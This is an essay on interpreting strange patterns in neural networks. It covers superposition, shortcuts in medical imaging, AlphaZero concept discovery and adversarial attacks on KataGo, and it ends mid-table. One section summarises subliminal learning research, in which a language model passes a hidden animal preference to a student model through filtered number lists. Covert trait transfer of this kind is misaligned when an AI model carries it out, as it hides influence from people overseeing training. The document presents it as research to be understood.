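Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the feature for "deer" by 0.1. An attacker who raises one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "deer", which is too little to matter. Raising all 50 by the same amount adds 0.5. The change to the image would look like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "deer".

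They tested this in small artificial networks that had to restore 100 known features after compressing them into 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these networks superposition and vulnerability to attack each affected the other.

The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis showed that sparse autoencoders reconstruct its activations more accurately after adversarial training, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict the same result, because if robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack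 raised the average number of active autoencoder entries in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. This fits the superposition explanation better, because in that explanation an attacker has to activate many features at once.

They acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes. They explain the relabelling experiment only briefly, suggesting that the altered images contain interfering combinations of useful features and that a new network can learn from these. But if the 50 features have nothing to do with deer, a network that learned to associate them with the label "deer" should do no better on real photographs of deer. The explanation still needs a link between the features that overlap in a network and the features that occur together in images.

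If they are right about the cause, though, an unreadable pattern such as a speckled image could be a mixture of many familiar concepts, each too weak to recognise, rather than one unfamiliar concept. A better tool might be able to separate the familiar concepts.

### Patterns created by processing

Buckner argues that some non-robust features may be processing artefacts, like lens flare. This adds a third possibility to a debate that is mostly about whether a strange pattern is a real property of the data or an error.

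How people interpret a pattern can depend on whether they know its cause. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower after it passes. A listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself changes its note. Weather forecasters who understand the effect use the same kind of shift in radar signals to estimate how fast rain is approaching.

Buckner's closest parallel to a neural network is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often approximate a repeating signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies. If the signal jumps suddenly from one level to another, the sum rises past the new level before it settles. Adding more waves moves this overshoot closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump's size. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but not to tell how high the signal goes.

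The relabelling experiment cannot rule out an origin of this kind. If networks built from similar operations all produced the same internal pattern when they processed photographs of deer, the pattern would predict the label on new photographs, a second network could learn it, and attacks based on it would transfer. Ilyas and colleagues observed these results, which show that the patterns are predictive but not whether they exist in the photographs independently of the networks. Buckner expects particular architectures and settings to produce particular artefacts, as with the checkerboards in generated images. The training method may also influence which artefacts appear, since Li and colleagues found that it affected the transfer of attacks more than the architecture did.

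Buckner also warns against the opposite mistake of calling a pattern an artefact because people can't see it. Some birds see plumage contrasts that most people don't, and a biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand why a mating display works. The contrasts also depend on the bird's visual system, so knowing that processing helps produce a pattern doesn't settle whether the pattern is real.

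People also use the word "artefact" in different ways. If it means a pattern that arises in processing, the Gibbs overshoot is always one. But many people use it for an unwanted pattern, and then whether the overshoot counts depends on the purpose. Buckner imagines applying the wave method to a recording of a heart's electrical activity. Someone timing the heartbeat may welcome the overshoot because it makes the jumps easier to find, but the same curve would give a dangerously wrong voltage to someone setting a pacemaker.

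Removing a method artifact makes an explanation more accurate, but removing a processing artifact that the classifier uses hides part of how the classifier works.

In a longer version of the argument, Buckner suggests testing experimentally whether a pattern is a processing artefact by trying to change the world through it. Migraine medicine can remove the aura that a flickering forest causes, but it has no effect on the forest. Buckner contrasts this with protein folding, where networks may depend on complicated "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain. If scientists could produce a particular fold by altering a fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is more than an artefact. Intervening on the model instead shows only whether the model uses a pattern, and a network can use an artefact as heavily as anything else.

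People may also see more of these patterns than researchers first assumed. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess which label a machine had given. Participants did well above chance, but many of the images contained visible shapes and textures, so the result is weaker evidence that people can see the very faint changes in the relabelling experiment.

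### Parallels in language models

Language models can also learn from data that seems to contain nothing relevant. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a "teacher" model passes a preference to a "student" through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything other than numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Then they asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

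For wolves, the untrained student gave an answer containing "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After training on the numbers, it did so 50.4% of the time, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training, which told the model it was Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

The effect also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The effect was weak when the correction was very simple or very complex, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. They therefore call it an artifact, although the student really did change. They could not test whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found a stronger and more consistent effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method.

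In subliminal learning, as in Wallace's distillation, one model picks up another's tendencies from data that looks meaningless to people. The comparison with images is less close. Non-robust features help a network classify photographs that no other network has generated or altered, but nothing suggests that the number patterns carry information about wolves outside the models involved.

*Unnatural languages* are garbled strings that a language model can treat much like ordinary sentences. They are a better match for non-robust features in one respect, because they contain real content that people miss. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for garbled versions of the instructions in LIMA, a small dataset for teaching models to follow requests. The researchers tuned three models on the garbled instructions and compared each with a copy tuned on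 the originals. The models tuned on garbled instructions won 49.78% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie.

Those scores alone don't prove that the models learned from the garbled text, because the models might have learned mostly from the answers, which stayed the same. The researchers also studied how models read such strings and concluded that the models ignore the irrelevant words and infer the meaning from the rest. If so, the models use ordinary concepts to read these alien-looking strings. An explanation listing the words a model relied on might look like nonsense at first, but a person could probably learn to follow it.

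## Shortcuts that make a correct explanation look wrong

Some strange patterns predict the label only because of how the data was collected. A model that relies on such a pattern has learned a shortcut, which will fail when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A classifier could go by shape, number of white pixels or location, and all three rules would pass a test on similar pictures. The network's accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had learned location.

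Unlike a shortcut, an unfamiliar concept would keep working when the data changed. An explanation of a single prediction can't show this difference, because both can look equally odd in a heatmap. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar confusion about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

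However, no rule works under every possible change. A classifier that relies on shape would fail on pictures of misshapen stars. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on where people want to use the model, as with the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

### A tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that computes statistics about small patches of an image and adds up the weighted results. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

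The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides a model's score among the pixels. For some photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner. That corner contained a small copyright tag, but someone who hadn't noticed it might have thought the tool was at fault. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had used the benchmark.

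Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the explanation by editing the photographs. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse when they erased the tag from its photograph, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they added the tag. Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. They showed this on individual images and did not report how often it happened, but the edits tested the model directly.

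The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network came to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps. Although the researchers had added the padding themselves, a heatmap that highlighted it correctly showed what the network was using.

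Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), it was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and failed when it could not see the person's face.

### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by detecting where an image came from, without using any information from the lungs.

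A network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

Zech and colleagues measured how well networks detected pneumonia using the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the combined test set. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

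A lower score in Indiana could have had other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. The researchers therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the first two hospital systems. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
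|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap between the two rates grew, the networks did better at the hospitals they were trained on and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its individual figures are imprecise, but the trend held whichever hospital had more cases.

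This is good evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital's identity, but weaker evidence that they used the token, because the heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals. The pneumonia networks may not have needed the token. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% confidence, so erasing the token would probably not have removed the shortcut.

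Some of these cues are obvious once someone looks for them. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The researchers later looked through the images and found that the emergency department's were stored with black and white reversed.

Removing a cue can also improve a model. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or the back. It did better than a standard classifier on images from an outside hospital system.

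### Questions reduced to nonsense

The tag and the token are things that people recognise. It is harder to interpret a result in which a model seems to rely on a meaningless fragment. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, produced such fragments by *input reduction*. If f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its answer y to a question x, the importance of a word is the confidence lost by deleting it:

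importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others and repeats this for as long as the model's answer stays the same. In one example, a model used a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the procedure had reduced the question to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

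The reduced reading questions averaged 2.27 words. People scored 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones, and they found the reduced questions hardly more sensible than questions shortened at random.

Feng and colleagues attribute this result to overconfidence. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to be unsure about a one-word question, so its confidence there means little. The paragraph about Tesla stayed intact throughout, so the model may also have been taking a shortcut, picking out a likely answer from the paragraph while largely ignoring the question. The result therefore doesn't show that the model relied on "did" to answer the original question.

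The early deletions are better evidence than the late ones because they leave the question nearly normal. In one example, a paragraph described where two American football teams had practised. The first word deleted from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", and the model's confidence barely changed. Without that word nobody could tell which team the question was about, so the model seems to have made little use of the team's name.

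The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them for being unsure about reduced inputs. The reading model's score on ordinary questions went from 77.41 to 78.03, and its reduced questions now averaged 4.97 words. The question about Tesla was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". The model did just as well without its confidence in the shortest fragments, so it probably hadn't relied on that confidence to get its answers. However, the extra training may also have changed which words it used.

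The researchers also shortened sentences for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, then gave the fragments to a model with a different design, which gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. The two models might be overconfident in similar ways, or the fragments might contain a real cue. A real cue is possible because the people who wrote that dataset's sentences had habits of wording that let a model learn the task from the second sentence alone.

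### Retraining on a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They blanked out pixels that contributed least to a network's confidence until only a small set remained. On CIFAR-10, networks were often at least 99% confident when they could see less than 5% of an image, or about 50 pixels. Four people who tried to classify images with 5% of the pixels left were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for whole images. (Guessing would give 10%.)

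Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*. To check whether it was more than misplaced confidence, they trained new networks on only the remaining pixels. If those pixels contained no information about the label, the new networks should have done no better than guessing. The results for ResNet18, a common design, were as follows.

| Network | Pixels visible in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
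| Trained on whole images | All | 95.17% |
| Trained on whole images | Selected 5% | 94.76% |
| Trained on whole images | Random 5% | 10.08% |
| Trained on selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96% |
| Trained on random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27% |

Retraining is useful because the original network's response to a mostly blank image is a poor guide to the information in it. The original network did no better than guessing on random pixels, yet a new network trained on them reached 51.27% accuracy. The selected pixels are much more informative than random ones, so the original network's confidence in them had some basis. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the benchmark.

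The selection procedure kept the pixels that best supported the class predicted by the first network, in the test images as well as the training images. The choice of pixels may therefore have passed the first network's answer on to the new one, much like the distillation that Eric Wallace proposed to explain the relabelling experiment. A control would be to select the pixels in each image that support a randomly chosen class, label the image with that class and train a new network. If this network could predict the chosen class for new images treated in the same way, the selection itself would be supplying information.

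Retraining also does not show that the first network relied on these pixels when it saw the whole image. Another ResNet18, trained on whole images from a different random start, recognised only 25.8% of the first network's fragments. Either the two networks relied on different signals, as Carter and colleagues suggest, or the first network recognised the fragments because it behaves oddly on mostly blank images.

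Better evidence of fragile reliance comes from networks trained on images with a random 20% of pixels removed, which makes it harder to depend on a few pixels. Accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.15% on ordinary images but rose from 75.08% to 80.35% on images that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. Some of that gain may have come from training on damaged images rather than from depending less on a few pixels.

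### Predicting race from medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social rather than biological construct. Radiologists generally believe that race is almost impossible to identify from a medical image. The networks' AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets not used in training.

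The networks still did well after Gichoya and colleagues filtered out so much coarse structure that radiologists could not tell the pictures were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same performance. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, performance fell, but the AUC was still at least 0.67. A scattered heatmap could therefore have been accurate, because the information was spread across the image.

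The researchers tested several possible explanations but could not find the cause. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference.

Later work attributes much of this ability to how hospitals take the images, although its success on outside data, judged alone, makes it look like an unfamiliar concept. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine is a major contributor, and that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey is enough to identify race, even though it discards all structure in the image. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical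 settings also matter. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of medical images in words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors.

Studies of other kinds of image also suggest that networks rely on something other than anatomy. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks given heart MRI scans responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts, and could still predict race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

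Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, ran a controlled experiment with heart ultrasound videos, from which networks predicted race much less well. When they varied how closely race was linked to age or sex in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the upper end, networks predicted race as well as they could predict age or sex. A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it is recognising something else that differs between racial groups.

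None of these studies fully explains the results for chest X-rays, and the causes may differ between types of scan. But they do show that testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. If hospitals share habits, such as which patients they X-ray in bed, a cue that depends on those habits will keep working at the new hospital unless the habits change.

A network's ability to predict race also doesn't show that diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that these models appear to, because other studies had found that they performed differently across racial groups. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* found about as much racial information in models trained to diagnose a single disease as in a network trained on everyday photographs. It concluded that the diagnostic models had learned race as a shortcut only slightly, if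 at all. *Drop the shortcuts*, however, found that diagnostic models can exploit demographic features, so whether they use race probably depends on the model and its training data.

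## Concepts found in game programs that outplay people

Researchers can check a strange result more quickly in chess and Go than in chest X-rays, where they needed several further studies to trace part of the race result to how hospitals take the images. In chess or Go, they can play on from a puzzling move many times and count the wins to find out whether the move was good, even if nobody knows why the program chose it.

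The most famous example is move 37 in the second game of a 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the match. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues treat the move as an example of knowledge that only the machine had. But the move alone doesn't show how AlphaGo found it. AlphaGo might have had a concept that Go players lacked, combined familiar concepts in a new way, or just calculated further ahead. Schut and colleagues count the first two as superhuman knowledge, so M − H, their term for knowledge that only the machine has, covers more than new concepts.

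### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses this output to explore possible continuations. A system trained this way might share few concepts with people.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network. They trained linear probes to read these concepts from its activations on positions from human games. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Others came from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that human experts helped design. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw description of the board and on a network with random weights. The probes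 usually did poorly on both controls and much better on the trained network, so they were detecting something the network had learned. AlphaZero's evaluations also came to imply piece values close to those chess teachers use.

The probes improved through the first half of the network and then levelled off or got worse. McGrath and colleagues also used an unsupervised method to break the activations into parts, and most of the parts in later layers remained unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in another chess network. The later layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or they may mostly select a move.

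McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's overall score, then examined its worst mistakes. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the result. If McGrath and colleagues are right, the probe's apparent errors arose partly because it correctly picked up the network looking ahead.

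Some of AlphaZero's preferences may be accidents of training. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared its replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability nearly as high. Experts consider the replies about equally good. A researcher who had studied only one of these networks could easily have mistaken its preference for a discovery about chess.

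### Turning a choice between moves into a concept

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody has labelled by using AlphaZero's choices in place of labels. They collected positions from its games in which two late versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Both versions played better than any human, so their disagreements were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. Schut (2025) reports 3,974 such positions in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*.

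For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for a list of weights v, one for each activation, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

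The result is a direction in which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the rejected one. Minimising the total size of the weights makes most of them zero. This is the same kind of sparsity prior that sparse autoencoders use. (As written, a list of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.)

Suppose the network has only three units and the minimum gap is 1. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 0, 1). The solution with the smallest total absolute weight is v = (0.5, 0, 0). After two moves the difference is (1, 0, 2), and v gives a gap of only 0.5. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (⅓, 0, ⅓). Each further comparison narrows the choice of weights, so Schut and colleagues also included rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred one. They left out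 pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might have been arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

The layers that Schut and colleagues focused on have 16,384 activations each, and v has a weight for each activation. A line of 20 moves with 15 branching points gives at most 300 comparisons. With so many more weights than comparisons, some v will almost always separate the lines, whether or not AlphaZero has a corresponding concept, so a solution is only a candidate.

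Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people already had. The vectors satisfied the conditions on about 92% of new examples for themes from a standard set of strategy puzzles, and about 76% for concepts from Stockfish's formula. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the vectors for the strategic themes, it solved more of the matching puzzles. This is good evidence that AlphaZero uses those directions, but the intervention covered only known themes, not the new candidates.

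### The teachability and novelty filters

Schut and colleagues reasoned that a real concept should help another player in new positions. For each candidate concept, they collected *prototypes*, other positions from AlphaZero's games where the same vector separates the preferred line from the rejected ones. They trained a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, to copy the final version's moves on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Before training, the student chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.

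As a control, a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. The student that had studied the prototypes learned to match AlphaZero on new prototypes faster, which rules out the possibility that any set of good moves would have taught it equally well.

A student's improvement after training on a concept's prototypes doesn't fully show that it learned that specific concept. In the published examples, training on prototypes also improved play on *random* positions more than training on random positions did, so the prototypes may simply have been more instructive chess puzzles. A stricter control would train one student on concept A and another on concept B, then test both on A. Schut came close to this with a map of related concepts. Students trained on one concept improved more on its neighbours than on unrelated concepts,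 even after adjusting for how easy each was to learn. This supports some specificity, though the published curves cover only two concepts.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the requirement that the student not already agree with AlphaZero, so many of the rejected candidates may have been concepts that AlphaZero learned early rather than meaningless vectors.

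The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They extracted the main directions in each set of activations and tried to rebuild the candidate vector v from k of them at a time. If v_human and v_AZ are the closest reconstructions, the novelty score is

‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AZ‖²

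A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector better than directions from human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing the *rank* of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board descriptions had almost equal ranks (728 and 730), so they concluded that a greater variety of positions couldn't explain the difference.

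But the result has a simpler explanation than new knowledge. AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, and that training didn't require fine distinctions between positions that occur only in human games. Schut and colleagues themselves used AlphaZero's games for the random-position control partly because they are closer to its training data. Equal ranks for the raw boards don't remove this problem, because two sets of games can use the same pieces and squares in very different combinations. The novelty score is also biased because the candidate vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so other AlphaZero games should reconstruct them better than human games do.

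Training the same kind of network on human games and repeating the comparison could separate these explanations. If human games then had the higher rank, the measure would reflect which games the network was trained on and would be weak evidence of who knows more chess.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

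| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 journal version. Schut's thesis gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16, and the journal's table still lists the 6-point gain that matches that score. Both versions report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the first set twice, because the players saw it again with solutions. Each player gave only 24 to 31 scored answers.

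In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away by advancing to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, though the detour looks pointless. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6 and has a losing position if it isn't. A strong player can follow that explanation and check it by moving the pawn back.

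The *concept* itself is harder to identify. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactical weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but they acknowledge that the exact connection between the two puzzles is unclear. Chess players already knew every element of these plans, but the combination surprised the grandmasters. AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in when it uses an idea, for example because it gives less weight to keeping valuable pieces.

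### What the grandmasters' gains show

Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. If all the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. Five of the eleven additional solutions came from one player.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. They also report that scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11, the total implied by the average, can't have a standard error below about 0.32, calculated in the usual way. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figures imply.

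A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues had used random positions as a control for the artificial students, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves from random positions, or studied one concept and took the test on another. The researchers had selected positions where the best move was hard to find, and the right answer was often one that a strong player would dismiss. In one puzzle, most players would press their attack by capturing with a rook, while AlphaZero moved its queen back to prepare play on the other side of the board. After seeing a dozen such solutions, a grandmaster could score better by distrusting the obvious move, without having learned any of the concepts.

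Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the players may have learned more generally to look for patterns that a chess engine would consider. Schut doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work with engines constantly, and adds that such general learning would be useful too. Both points are fair, but the second supports only AlphaZero's value as a teacher, whereas the study was meant to show that particular vectors correspond to concepts that people can learn.

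Differences in puzzle difficulty are less worrying. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last tests at random, so neither test should have been systematically easier. But each test had only four puzzles per concept, so luck could account for much of the change on any one concept. Giving half the players the two sets in reverse order would have helped.

The scores could understate or overstate what players learned. In some puzzles in the Schut and colleagues preprint, AlphaZero's move was one of several adequate ones, so a player could choose a good move and get no credit. Schut and colleagues also report that in the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores indicate. But scoring by agreement with AlphaZero also rewards players for imitating its habits, and the four training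 runs showed that some of its strong preferences are arbitrary. A fairer score would use a different engine to measure how much each move improves or damages the position.

The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. It gives raw counts as well as percentages, and notes that the lessons may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. It describes the study as a proof of concept and recommends a larger one. No direct replication seems to have appeared. Outsiders can't reanalyse the study in detail because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the researchers have withheld the players' individual answers for privacy.

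Other researchers have taken up parts of the method. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) compares better and worse lines in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and uses sparse autoencoders to find the concepts. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score an explanation of a chess move by how well the pattern it describes carries over to new positions. Language models did poorly when asked directly for explanations, often because they described surface details of the board. Their average score nearly tripled when they looked for properties that appeared in one continuation but not the other. Testing an explanation on new positions is better than judging whether it sounds right, but it doesn't establish that the engine chose the move for that reason. A pattern can be useful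 to a student even if the engine doesn't use it in its calculation.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak strategies

Concepts inside a superhuman program are not necessarily sound, as experiments with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, show. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

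The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by exploiting one mistake. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, and often until the move before. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Other people have since used the trick against several other programs.

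Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring-shaped groups changed the same channels in a similar way, so they are probably connected to the mistake. Someone who had found these channels before the attack was known could easily have concluded that KataGo had discovered a subtle principle about rings. That conclusion would have been wrong even though the tool had described the network correctly.

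After KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions, the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also tried their own stronger defence, alternating nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
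|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
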